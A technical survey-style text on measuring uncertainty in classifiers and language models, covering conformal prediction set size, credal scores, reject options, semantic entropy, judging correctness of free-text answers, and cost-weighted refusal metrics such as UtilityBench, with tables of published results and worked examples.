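A conformal method tends to list more labels when the classifier's probabilities are less decisive, so researchers often use the size of a prediction set as an uncertainty score. If size works as a score, inputs whose top label is wrong should get longer lists than inputs whose top label is right, and error AUROC can test this. Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, ran the test on seven combinations of network and image collection. They kept each trained network fixed and drew ten random splits of its test images. In each split, 5,000 images (2,677 for Caltech-101) set the cut-offs and another 1,000 measured error AUROC. With APS, the mean results were:

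| Images | Classes | Accuracy | Set size, 90% coverage | Set size, 95% | Set size, 99% | One minus largest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.4% | 69.3% | 75.4% | 88.2% | 91.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 | 93.2% | 60.3% | 68.2% | 88.1% | 90.8% |
| Caltech-101 | 101 | 88.4% | 68.5% | 67.3% | 63.4% | 82.4% |
| ImageNet-V2, ResNetv2-50 | 1,000 | 68.9% | 76.6% | 71.4% | 63.6% | 83.4% |
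| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 68.8% | 80.4% | 80.1% | 77.3% | 83.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 63.2% | 83.0% | 82.9% | 82.0% | 86.3% |
| ImageNet-V2, ResNet-18 | 1,000 | 57.3% | 80.5% | 79.5% | 77.2% | 83.8% |

Set size gives some indication of which predictions are wrong in every row, but always less than the largest softmax probability, which needs no held-out data. The same holds for the three other scoring rules in the study. Set size had a lower mean error AUROC than the largest softmax probability in all 84 combinations of network, scoring rule and coverage level.

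### Ties and the coverage level

With K classes, a set can have only K + 1 different sizes, counting the empty set. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) raises this objection too, and the problem is worse than the count suggests because most sets in an easy task have the same size. Suppose every set contains one or two labels, and that a share a of wrong predictions and a share b of right ones get two. Counting ties as one half,

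error AUROC = ½ + (a − b) / 2

If 25% of wrong predictions and 5% of right ones get a second label, the result is 0.60, about what APS achieved on Fashion-MNIST at 90% coverage. A second label would be five times as common among wrong predictions as among right ones, but most wrong predictions would still have the same set size as most right ones.

The number of errors that get a larger set depends on the coverage level and the classifier's accuracy. The Fashion-MNIST network is right 93% of the time, so sets with 90% coverage could omit the true label for all of its errors. At 99% coverage, the sets must include the true label for at least 85% of the errors, and each of those sets has at least two labels. The CIFAR-100 network is wrong for 31% of images, so even 90% coverage requires larger sets for about two thirds of its errors.

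But raising the coverage level doesn't always help. On ImageNet-V2 with the better network, error AUROC fell from 76.6% at 90% coverage to 63.6% at 99%. This is probably because the size of very large APS sets depends mostly on the unlikely labels, not on whether the network's first choice is right. Users normally choose the coverage level for other reasons, such as how often a list of diagnoses may omit the true one, and set size may be a poor score for detecting errors at that level.

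With LAC, set size can even rank predictions backwards. On CIFAR-10 at 90% coverage, its error AUROC was 23.6%. When Chau and colleagues added the top label to every empty set, the AUROC became exactly 50%, so no set can have had more than one label. LAC produces empty sets for the least confident predictions, so those sets had size 0 while the others had size 1. The accuracy and coverage imply that about 8% of the sets were empty and that roughly four in ten of the corresponding predictions were wrong. Treating empty sets as the most uncertain would raise the AUROC from 23.6% to 76.4%.

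Under APS, by contrast, only very confident predictions get empty sets, because its random element can exclude the top label only if that label's probability is above the cut-off. Adding the missing labels changed APS's result on Fashion-MNIST only from 60.3% to 59.9%.

### Credal alternatives to set size

Chau and colleagues argue that set size is a poor score because it reflects only one coverage level. Conformal prediction gives every label a p-value, which is roughly the share of held-out examples whose true label fitted at least as badly as that label does. A set with 90% coverage contains the labels with p-values above 0.10. If one photograph has p-values of 1, 0.09 and 0.02 for its three labels and another has 1, 0.02 and 0.01, both get a one-label set, even though the second label has a much higher p-value in the first photograph.

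The proposed scores use all the p-values, by way of a credal set, which is a collection of probability distributions. Here it contains every distribution that gives no group of labels more probability than the highest p-value in the group. (The top label's p-value is first raised to 1, as otherwise no distribution would qualify.) The runner-up can have a probability of up to 0.09 in the first photograph but only 0.02 in the second. Chau and colleagues measure the extent of the credal set in five ways:

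- the second-largest p-value (0.09 and 0.02 for the two photographs), which is also the largest gap between the highest and lowest probability that the credal set allows for any group of labels;
- "fuzziness", the sum of all p-values except the largest (0.11 and 0.03);
- the generalised Hartley measure, which averages the base-2 logarithm of set size over all coverage levels (0.10 and 0.03);
- a "saturating" version that averages 1 − 1/size instead, so that labels far down the list hardly count;
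- the difference between the highest and lowest entropy among the distributions.

All five take little computation once the p-values are sorted. The next table compares set size at 90% coverage with whichever of the five did best, a choice that slightly favors the five over set size. SAPS is a scoring rule that uses only the largest probability and each label's rank.

| Scoring rule | CIFAR-100: size | CIFAR-100: best credal | Caltech-101: size | Caltech-101: best credal | Fashion-MNIST: size | Fashion-MNIST: best credal |
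|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | 81.2% | 83.3% | 57.8% | 89.5% | 30.2% | 92.0% |
| APS | 80.4% | 82.9% | 68.5% | 75.1% | 60.3% | 89.6% |
| RAPS | 80.6% | 82.9% | 68.6% | 75.1% | 60.3% | 89.6% |
| SAPS | 78.7% | 82.5% | 75.6% | 81.4% | 59.4% | 64.8% |

Under LAC, the Hartley measure had a higher error AUROC than set size on all seven combinations, at every coverage level tested. It also did better than the largest probability on four of the seven, with the biggest gain on Caltech-101 (89.5% against 82.4%). But the second-largest softmax probability alone reached 88.8% on that dataset, with no conformal step. Chau and colleagues explain that, under LAC, the second-largest p-value is only a rescaled version of this probability, and that the rescaling can create ties but can't reverse the order. Most of the gain on Caltech-101 therefore comes from using the second-largest probability, not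 from the credal set.

Under APS, RAPS and SAPS, the largest probability did better than all five credal scores on all seven combinations. For SAPS, this is because the p-values for the lower labels depend only on rank and the largest probability, apart from random draws, so a credal score can add noise to the ranking but no information. On Fashion-MNIST, where many predictions probably have a largest probability near 1, the random draws could easily affect the ranking more than the small differences between those probabilities do.

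RAPS has a different weakness at high coverage. Its penalty on low-ranked labels, which keeps sets small, also makes their sizes more similar. On CIFAR-100 at 99% coverage, the error AUROC of set size was 61.6% with RAPS and 77.3% with APS.

These results show that a single set size discards useful information, but they don't justify replacing the largest probability in general. Chau and colleagues don't claim to have found the best score. Each combination's network was trained only once and used for all ten splits, so the small differences might disappear after retraining.

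### Rejecting as listing every label

A classifier that rejects its uncertain predictions can be described as a method for making prediction sets. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016) treats a rejection as the set of all K labels, since neither rules out any label. Pignet and colleagues use the same construction, in which the classifier returns its one predicted label when the uncertainty score is below a threshold and all K labels otherwise.

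Such a set can miss the true label only if the classifier accepts the prediction and the prediction is wrong. Its miscoverage, the probability that the set omits the true label, therefore equals the undetected-error rate:

coverage = 1 − undetected-error rate

Accepted predictions have sets of size 1 and rejected ones have sets of size K, so

mean set size = acceptance rate + K × rejection rate

For the ten predictions, with errors at positions 4, 8 and 10, suppose that K = 5:

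| Coverage | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions rejected | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Mean set size | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Mean set size, oracle ranking | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

The confident error at position 4 raises the mean set size at 100% coverage from 2.2 to 3.8, because the classifier must reject that error and every less certain prediction. AUGRC is the average miscoverage of these all-or-nothing sets over all acceptance rates.

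Pignet and colleagues link the coverage of these sets to the selective error, which is a mistake because miscoverage is a share of all inputs, including the rejected ones.

Ordinary prediction sets can reach the same coverage with fewer labels because their sizes can fall between one and K. Suppose the classifier ranked the true labels second, second and third for its three errors. Listing one label for positions 1 to 3, two for positions 4 to 9 and three for position 10 gives 100% coverage with a mean size of 1.8. The sets are smaller because they use the order of the classifier's lower-ranked labels, which rejection does not use.

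*Set-valued classification* (2021) notes that a rejection could also correspond to an empty set. Coverage is then the share of inputs that the classifier accepts and labels correctly, so it cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy. LAC behaved this way on CIFAR-10 at 90% coverage, returning either one label or none.

### Accepting only one-label sets

Some medical studies use prediction sets as a reject option, accepting a prediction only when its set has exactly one label. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) object in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* that the coverage target doesn't control how often those labels are right. In a two-class problem, 90% coverage could mean that 80% of patients get one correct label, 10% get one wrong label and 10% get both. It could also mean that 90% get both labels and 10% get one wrong label. One-label sets are right 89%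 of the time in the first case and never in the second.

Mehrtens and colleagues found that, on photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion, one-label sets contained the true label more often than the target required. They attribute this to the network's confidence and recommend setting a threshold on that confidence directly, using a method that guarantees the accuracy of the accepted labels.

Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, show that the error rate of one-label sets is at least predictable when there are two classes. An empty set always misses the true label and a two-label set never does, so all other misses must come from one-label sets:

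error rate of one-label sets = (α − share of empty sets) / share of one-label sets

where α is the permitted miscoverage. If α is 5% and 1,000 new patients produce 10 empty and 800 one-label sets, the estimate is (50 − 10)/800, or 5%. No one needs to know the patients' true diagnoses to compute it. The estimate is only as good as the assumed coverage, though. With 1,000 held-out examples, chance variation in coverage alone could easily move it to 4% or 6%.

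Mehrtens and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about two-class problems, but users still can't choose the rejection rate freely. On a data set on the biodegradability of chemicals, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that at most about 40% of prediction sets had exactly one label at any coverage level, so the rejection rate couldn't go below about 60%. The formula fails with three or more classes, because a two-label set can also leave out the true label.

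They interpret an empty set as a sign of novelty and a two-label set as a sign of ambiguity. This interpretation suits their nearest-neighbour rule, which measures how far an input is from known examples, but not LAC, which can return an empty set because two labels have nearly equal probabilities.

### Whether sets grow on hard inputs

Mean set size can't show whether a method gives larger sets to harder inputs. A method that lists two labels for every image has a mean set size of 2.0. So does a method that lists one label for the easiest 80% of images and six for the hardest 20%, and both could have 90% coverage. But only the second method's set sizes help identify which predictions are likely to be wrong.

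Zhang and Bates (2026) prove in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* that when a classifier receives extra data, such as a sharper version of an image, the fall in mean prediction-set size approximately measures how much those data reveal about the label. This justifies comparing sources of data by mean set size, but the result is about averages and doesn't establish that an individual large set signals an error.

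Jang and Lee call prediction sets adaptive when harder inputs get larger sets, and they devised a measure of this, T-SS. It uses the same 50 noise-sorted groups of ImageNet images as their coverage comparison. For each group, they compute the mean set size and the mean rank of the true label, their measure of difficulty. T-SS is the R² of a straight line fitted to the 50 points, with a minus sign if harder groups get smaller sets. They sort by noise because sorting by the true label's rank would make most groups identical, with the true label always ranked first.

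Each trial in the validation of T-SS drew 2,000 images at random, repeatedly compared samples of 100, and recorded how often the harder sample had the larger mean set size. The results of 1,000 trials were then correlated with five metrics. T-SS had the strongest correlation in 24 of the 36 combinations of nine classifiers and four scoring rules. In the other 12, the strongest was "Deficit", which counts how many more labels a set would need to reach the true one. Two common metrics that compare coverage between sets of different sizes had correlations close to zero in most cases.

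The comparison favoured T-SS because both T-SS and the standard it was judged against compare mean set size with the mean rank of the true label, while the coverage metrics were designed to measure something else.

At 90% and 95% coverage, the results were as follows. The last two columns are for one large vision transformer (ViT-L-16) at 90% coverage.

| Method | Mean T-SS, 90% | Mean T-SS, 95% | Mean set size | Largest coverage gap in any group |
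|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | 0.54 | 0.68 | 1.05 | 46 points |
| APS | 0.64 | 0.60 | 9.20 | 7.5 points |
| RAPS | 0.62 | 0.65 | 1.29 | 18 points |
| SAPS | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.41 | 4 points |
| LAC with a cut-off for each group | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.33 | 4 points |

LAC produced the smallest sets for the vision transformer, but in one group they contained the true label only about 44% of the time. Large sets aren't necessarily adaptive either. With a ResNet-50, APS produced sets averaging 34.6 labels at 90% coverage, but its T-SS was only 0.21.

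The last row is Jang and Lee's method, which sorts inputs by their sensitivity to noise and sets a separate cut-off for each group. It adapts well, and its sets are only slightly larger than LAC's. However, part of its advantage comes from the evaluation, which sorts the images by the same noise test. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) avoids predefined groups by training a model to predict, from the input, whether the set contains the true label. If that model does better than a constant guess, coverage varies across inputs.

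When the required coverage fell to 80%, LAC's T-SS was negative for eight of the nine classifiers. All eight were more than 80% accurate, so LAC could return empty sets for hard images, as it did on CIFAR-10. T-SS also tends to fall as classifiers improve, because the true label ranks first in most groups and difficulty hardly varies. This makes T-SS unsuitable for comparing classifiers, though it can still be used to compare methods on the same classifier.

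Even with a high T-SS, set size may not identify individual wrong predictions. Averaging over the 400 images in each group removes most of the variation between images. If the mean set size is four labels in a hard group and two in an easy group, many wrong predictions in the hard group may still have one-label sets. Jang and Lee didn't measure error AUROC, which compares the set size of each wrong prediction with that of each right one. It counts a pair as a tie if the sets are the same size and as misordered if the right prediction's set is larger.

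## Rejecting uncertain answers from language models

A language model can phrase the same answer in many ways, so a low probability for one wording does not necessarily mean that the model is uncertain about the answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a score that measures uncertainty about meaning, and tests it with error AUROC and the area under the accuracy-rejection curve.

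### Semantic entropy

The method asks the model the same question ten times and lets chance vary the replies. It puts two replies in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model checks. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the total probability of the replies in group c. If a model doesn't reveal its probabilities, P(c) is simply the share of the ten replies that fall in the group. When seven replies name Paris and three name Lyon, semantic entropy is 0.61. When all ten name Paris, it is zero, however much the wording varies. If no two replies used the same words, treating each wording as a separate answer would give 2.30 in both cases.

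Semantic entropy can only detect errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If a model has learned a false fact and repeats it every time, its semantic entropy is zero. The grouping of answers by meaning can also fail. One model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The method treated these as different answers, so a correct reply looked uncertain.

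Farquhar and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five collections of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, web searches and school arithmetic. They used 400 test questions from each. The models had to answer from memory, because they made too few errors when they could read the reference passages. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and collection, the results were:

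| Uncertainty score | Error AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), based on the model's own probability that its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy also had the largest area under the accuracy-rejection curve. This area is one minus the AURC, which Geifman and colleagues proposed in 2018, although Farquhar and colleagues call the area a new measure.

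In another test, GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people, and the researchers checked 150 claims from them by hand. Semantic entropy again did best on both metrics. Once users rejected 20% of the claims, however, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True). This advantage must have been small or limited to a short part of the curve, since semantic entropy still had the larger area under it.

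### Semantic entropy in later tests

Researchers now use semantic entropy mainly as a baseline, and newer scores often beat it. *LProp* (2026) introduces a score for language-model agents that gather evidence in several steps. In its tests, all scores rated the same answers, so differences in accuracy couldn't affect the comparison between them. On HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from several documents, the results were:

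| Model | Semantic entropy: error AUROC | LProp: error AUROC | Semantic entropy: area under the accuracy-rejection curve | LProp: area under the accuracy-rejection curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.753 | 0.808 | 0.799 | 0.832 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.830 | 0.903 | 0.734 | 0.791 |

The new score does better on both metrics for each model, but the two metrics rank the models differently. Semantic entropy ranks errors better with Qwen2.5 but has a smaller rejection area, probably because Qwen2.5 got fewer questions right. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports the same pattern across question types for Falcon-7B-Instruct. Error AUROC was higher on life-science questions than on trivia (0.831 against 0.791), but the rejection area was smaller (0.499 against 0.549).

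In the later study, semantic entropy's AUROC for detecting that model's errors averaged 0.74 across the five collections. Farquhar and colleagues had found values between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model they tested, including this one. The two studies may have sampled or judged the answers differently.

To measure how much information about correctness is in the meanings of sampled answers, Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was right. With features of these meanings alone, the classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.871–0.884 on trivia questions across three models. Adding token probabilities, internal states and attention patterns raised the AUROC to 0.900–0.910. The meanings therefore carried most of the usable information, but obtaining them took 20 extra answers per question, while the added features came from a single pass through the model.

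When several models answer the same question, one can pool their replies before computing the entropy. Yu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *CUSP*, show that the pooled entropy is the sum of the models' average entropy and a measure of their disagreement. Three models that are each certain of a different answer have the same pooled entropy as three models that each give those answers equal probability. The entropy comes entirely from disagreement in the first case and entirely from the individual models' uncertainty in the second.

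One study tested groups of three models on science questions with images. Among small open models, pooled entropy was the best score, with an error AUROC of 0.764 and a rejection area of 0.889, and it did better than choosing the model with the lowest semantic entropy. Among commercial models, the disagreement part alone was best (0.819 and 0.910). The two metrics agreed on the best score in both cases.

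### Judging whether an answer is right

All these results depend on how researchers decide which answers are right. With a fixed list of labels, a program compares the predicted label with the true one. With free text, researchers measure the answer's word overlap with a reference answer, compare numerical representations of the two texts, or have another language model or people judge the answer.

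Grading answers by word overlap can mark a correct answer as wrong because it is long. ROUGE-L, a common measure, finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share. Its F1 version combines the share of the answer's words in that sequence (precision) with the share of the reference's words in it (recall). Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris". Precision is 1/6, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.29. Researchers have used cut-offs from 0.1 to 1.0 for the score that counts as correct, so this answer would be right in one study and wrong in another.

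Such mistakes matter most when they are related to the uncertainty score. If they are unrelated to it, they shrink every score's advantage over guessing by the same factor:

measured AUROC − ½ = (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − ½)

where a is the share of "right" verdicts that are correct and b is the share of "wrong" verdicts that are correct. With a = b = 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. The order of the scores stays the same, apart from chance.

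If a judge's mistakes depend on answer length, they can reverse the ranking of uncertainty scores. For example, suppose half of 100 answers are right and half are long, with no connection between the two, and the judge accepts only the 25 that are both right and short. Length has a true AUROC of 0.50, so it is useless as an uncertainty score. But 50 of the 75 rejected answers are long and all the accepted ones are short, so its measured AUROC is 0.83. A score with a true AUROC of 0.80 and no relation to length would measure only 0.70.

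Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, found this problem in real evaluations. They compared seven ways of judging correctness across eight uncertainty scores, four models and four question datasets. Changing only the judging method changed the ranking of the scores. Answer length alone was competitive with proper uncertainty scores when word overlap or text similarity decided correctness, but ranked last when a language model did.

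The sequence probability, a common basis for uncertainty scores, is the product of the probabilities of all the words (or parts of words) in an answer, so it tends to fall as the answer gets longer. Semantic entropy can also depend on length if it is calculated from these products. Farquhar and colleagues reduce this effect by averaging the log-probabilities over the length of the answer. The version of semantic entropy that only counts replies doesn't use the products.

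Santilli and colleagues had four people assess each of 450 answers to find out which judgements to trust. Language-model judges agreed best with the human assessors, followed by the recall version of ROUGE-L. The length of an answer doesn't directly affect ROUGE-L recall, but a model can raise its score by listing several answers. For example, "Paris or Lyon" has full recall when the reference is "Paris".

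Santilli and colleagues recommend using language models to judge whether answers are correct, after checking their judgements against human ones for each new task. They also warn against using the same model to judge answers and to help compute the uncertainty score. A model that is confident in a false answer may also mark it as correct, which would make its confidence look more reliable than it is.

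### How software computes the rejection area

Results also depend on how the software defines the rejection area. In LM-Polygraph, a library for testing uncertainty scores on language models, *Source code for lm_polygraph.ue_metrics.pred_rej_area* sorts the answers by uncertainty, computes the average quality of the retained answers at each rejection rate, and averages these values. Quality can be binary (right or wrong) or graded, such as word overlap. The calculation covers all rejection rates by default, but a setting of 0.5 stops it at 50% rejection.

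The code labels this area "prr", after the prediction rejection ratio. Malinin and Gales, however, defined that ratio with the error over all answers. For the ten predictions used throughout, comparing each area with those for random and oracle rankings gives three different ratios:

| What the curve shows | Rejection rates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Errors left among all answers (Malinin and Gales) | All | 0.52 |
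| Quality of retained answers (LM-Polygraph's default) | All | 0.62 |
| Quality of retained answers | Below one half | 0.49 |

Liang and colleagues also define the ratio through AURC, which gives 0.62. Only Malinin and Gales's definition can be converted into an error AUROC, so a reader needs to know which one a study used.

### Do the metrics agree on the best method?

In text classification, more elaborate uncertainty scores often have little advantage over the largest softmax probability. In *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) applied nine metrics to uncertainty scores for a network that labels sentences as simple or complex in several languages. The largest softmax probability did well on nearly all the metrics. Two scores based on Monte Carlo dropout did well on calibration, especially in English. Averaging the probabilities over dropout runs was clearly better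 than the plain softmax score on only one metric, the quality of the predictions left after rejecting the least certain 5%.

Which of two uncertainty scores does better can depend on the mix of questions, even under a single metric. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) uses published LM-Polygraph results for 35 uncertainty scores on 11,019 questions from four collections. For one pair of scores, shifting about 13% of the total weight between collections was enough to put the score that had been behind ahead by one point of AUROC. On a separate part of the data, the same reversal took about 17%. Reversals can happen because the AUROC of a mixture also compares answers across collections, such as wrong arithmetic answers with right trivia answers. The researchers selected their examples to show reversals, so the result can't be used to estimate how common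 they are.

Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, used error ranking, AURC, coverage and set size on the same questions. The study tested two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the Arabic-focused Jais-adapted-7B-chat, on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic multiple-choice questions. The English questions have four options and the Arabic ones four to six. At 90% coverage, after temperature scaling, the results were:

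| Model and language | Accuracy | Error AUROC | Mean share of options in the set | Sets with one option | Sets with every option | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56.1% | 0.734 | 63% | 23% | 25% | 0.068 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43.0% | 0.646 | 78% | 5% | 40% | 0.035 |
| Jais, English | 36.9% | 0.600 | 86% | 1% | 55% | 0.042 |
| Jais, Arabic | 30.8% | 0.579 | 89% | 0.2% | 67% | 0.042 |

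Error AUROC and set size rank the four cases in the same order as accuracy does, so their agreement may only reflect differences in accuracy. Calibration error ranks the cases differently and is worst for Qwen in English, which is the best case by the other measures. After scaling, Jais gives almost every question a confidence close to its low overall accuracy. This keeps its calibration error small but gives users little help in finding its mistakes.

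The benefit of rejection varied as much as could be expected from the AUROC values. When Qwen answered only the 20% of English questions on which it was most confident, its error rate fell from 43.9% to 9.8%.

Mariya compared ways of computing uncertainty only by building prediction sets with and without temperature scaling, and the result depends on the metric. For Qwen in English, scaling cut the calibration error from 0.388 to 0.068, but the mean set size stayed at 2.51 options. The share of sets with a single option fell from 30% to 23%, which is worse for users who want one answer, while the share listing every option fell from 33% to 25%, which is better. Scaling can't change error AUROC or AURC, because the study ranks answers by the gap between the two highest log-scores, and scaling divides every gap by the same number.

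#### Set size when there are few options

Jais's Arabic prediction sets reach the target coverage of 90%, but they contain 89% of the options, barely fewer than the 90% that random guessing would include on average.

Having more options leaves more room for differences. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) uses MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions with up to ten options. It examines what happens when researchers set the cut-off with a model running under one configuration, such as a certain numerical precision and sampling temperature, and then use it under another. The target was 90% coverage with LAC, the rule that lists every option above a fixed probability:

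| How the cut-off was set | Qwen2.5-1.5B: coverage | Qwen2.5-1.5B: mean size | Qwen2.5-3B: coverage | Qwen2.5-3B: mean size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same configuration | 89.9% | 7.78 | 89.8% | 6.96 |
| Different configuration, average | 82.1% | 7.04 | 83.5% | 6.64 |
| Different configuration, worst case | 68.5% | 5.32 | 69.1% | 4.44 |
| Most cautious cut-off | 97.7% | 9.05 | 99.2% | 9.26 |

The mismatched sets are shorter, but they miss the right answer too often. The most cautious cut-off produces sets that contain nearly every option. With another cautious method, the larger model reached 100% coverage with an average of 9.46 options. So on this benchmark, set size can hardly distinguish between methods near full coverage, which is where the differences were largest on ImageNet.

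### Errors with unequal costs

AURC counts a wrong film title and a wrong drug dose as one error each. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, assembled 15,000 questions with an estimated cost of error for each. Half have an answer, and the model should refuse the other half because they lack information or contain a false premise. A response earns:

- +1 for a right answer;
- −L for a wrong answer, where L is the cost for that question;
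- +1 for refusing a question that has no proper answer;
- −C for refusing a question that does have one, with C = 2 in the main tests.

To estimate L, the researchers had language models compare four questions at a time and select the ones where failure would have the most and the least serious consequences. A statistical model turned these choices into a severity score for each question, which the researchers converted into a value of L. They also checked some of the models' choices against human judgements. Such choices can show that a wrong dose is worse than a wrong film title, but how much worse depends partly on the conversion.

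#### When to answer

If an answer is right with probability p, its expected utility is p − (1 − p)L. Answering a question that has an answer is better than refusing when this is at least −C, which gives

p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L)

This is Chow's rule with a separate threshold for each question. With C = 2 and a penalty of 20 for an error, the model should answer only if its answer has at least an 86% probability of being correct. If the penalty is only 2, the model should always answer, since a wrong answer is no worse than a refusal.

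#### A cost-weighted area

UtilityBench uses a metric called UtilityAUC. At each acceptance rate, the metric keeps the most confident responses, replaces the rest with refusals, and averages the utility over all questions. It then averages these values over all acceptance rates and rescales the result between the worst and best possible values for the same questions. As in AUGRC, the weight of an error falls in equal steps from the most confident response to the least confident.

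The ten predictions show how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose all ten questions have answers, and the three wrong responses concern a film, a sports result and a drug dose. The first two errors cost 2 each and the dose error costs 20. Here are three ways to rank the same responses, with the utility area before rescaling:

| Positions of the errors | Error AUROC | AURC | Utility area |
|---|---|---|---|
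| Dose 4, film 8, sport 10 | 0.762 | 0.153 | −1.955 |
| Film 4, sport 8, dose 10 | 0.762 | 0.153 | −0.875 |
| Film 3, sport 8, dose 10 | 0.714 | 0.187 | −0.905 |

The areas are negative because each refusal lowers utility here; even ten right answers would give −0.5. The first two rankings have the same AURC, but a user who accepts the five most certain answers gets a wrong dose from one and a wrong film title from the other. The ranking with the film error at position 3 has a worse AURC and error AUROC than the one with the dose error at position 4, but a much better utility area. AUGRC would also be better for the ranking with the dose error (0.095 against 0.105), so the reversal comes from the utilities, not from how the metrics weight positions.

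So ranking answers by their probability of error, which is best for error AUROC and AURC, is no longer always best. A dose answer with a 5% risk of error has an expected utility of 0.95 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05. A film answer with a 30% risk has an expected utility of 0.70 − 0.30 × 2 = 0.10. The film answer should therefore be accepted first, although it is six times as likely to be wrong.

#### Twenty models

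Lei and colleagues tested 20 models with their extended reasoning switched off. These are six of them:

| Model | UtilityAUC | Right answers to answerable questions | Refusals of unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.823 | 61.7% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.820 | 60.6% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 0.757 | 61.0% | 88.0% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.748 | 60.5% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 | 0.735 | 60.8% | 79.6% |
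| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.730 | 75.0% | 62.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered the most questions correctly of the 20 models but ranked 14th by UtilityAUC. Compared with Gemini 3.6 Flash, it gained utility in subjects where errors carry a small penalty but lost more in subjects where the penalty is large.

Lei and colleagues also note that Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.5 Plus and MiMo V2.5 have nearly the same accuracy on answerable questions but different UtilityAUC. They take this as support for their theorem that UtilityAUC can distinguish systems that make errors equally often. However, these models also differ in how often they decline unanswerable questions, which is a simpler explanation. Based on the published figures, the rank correlation of UtilityAUC across all 20 models is 0.77 with correct refusals and only 0.18 with correct answers.

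The main test also gave every answer a confidence of 1 and every refusal a confidence of 0, because the probabilities of many commercial models aren't available. It therefore measures when models refuse, but not whether their most serious mistakes get the lowest confidence.

Extended reasoning didn't reliably improve these choices. All four models tested with it gave more right answers but fewer correct refusals. UtilityAUC rose from 0.699 to 0.732 for GPT-5.6 Luna at the highest setting, fell from 0.748 to 0.691 for MiMo V2.5, and barely changed for the other two.
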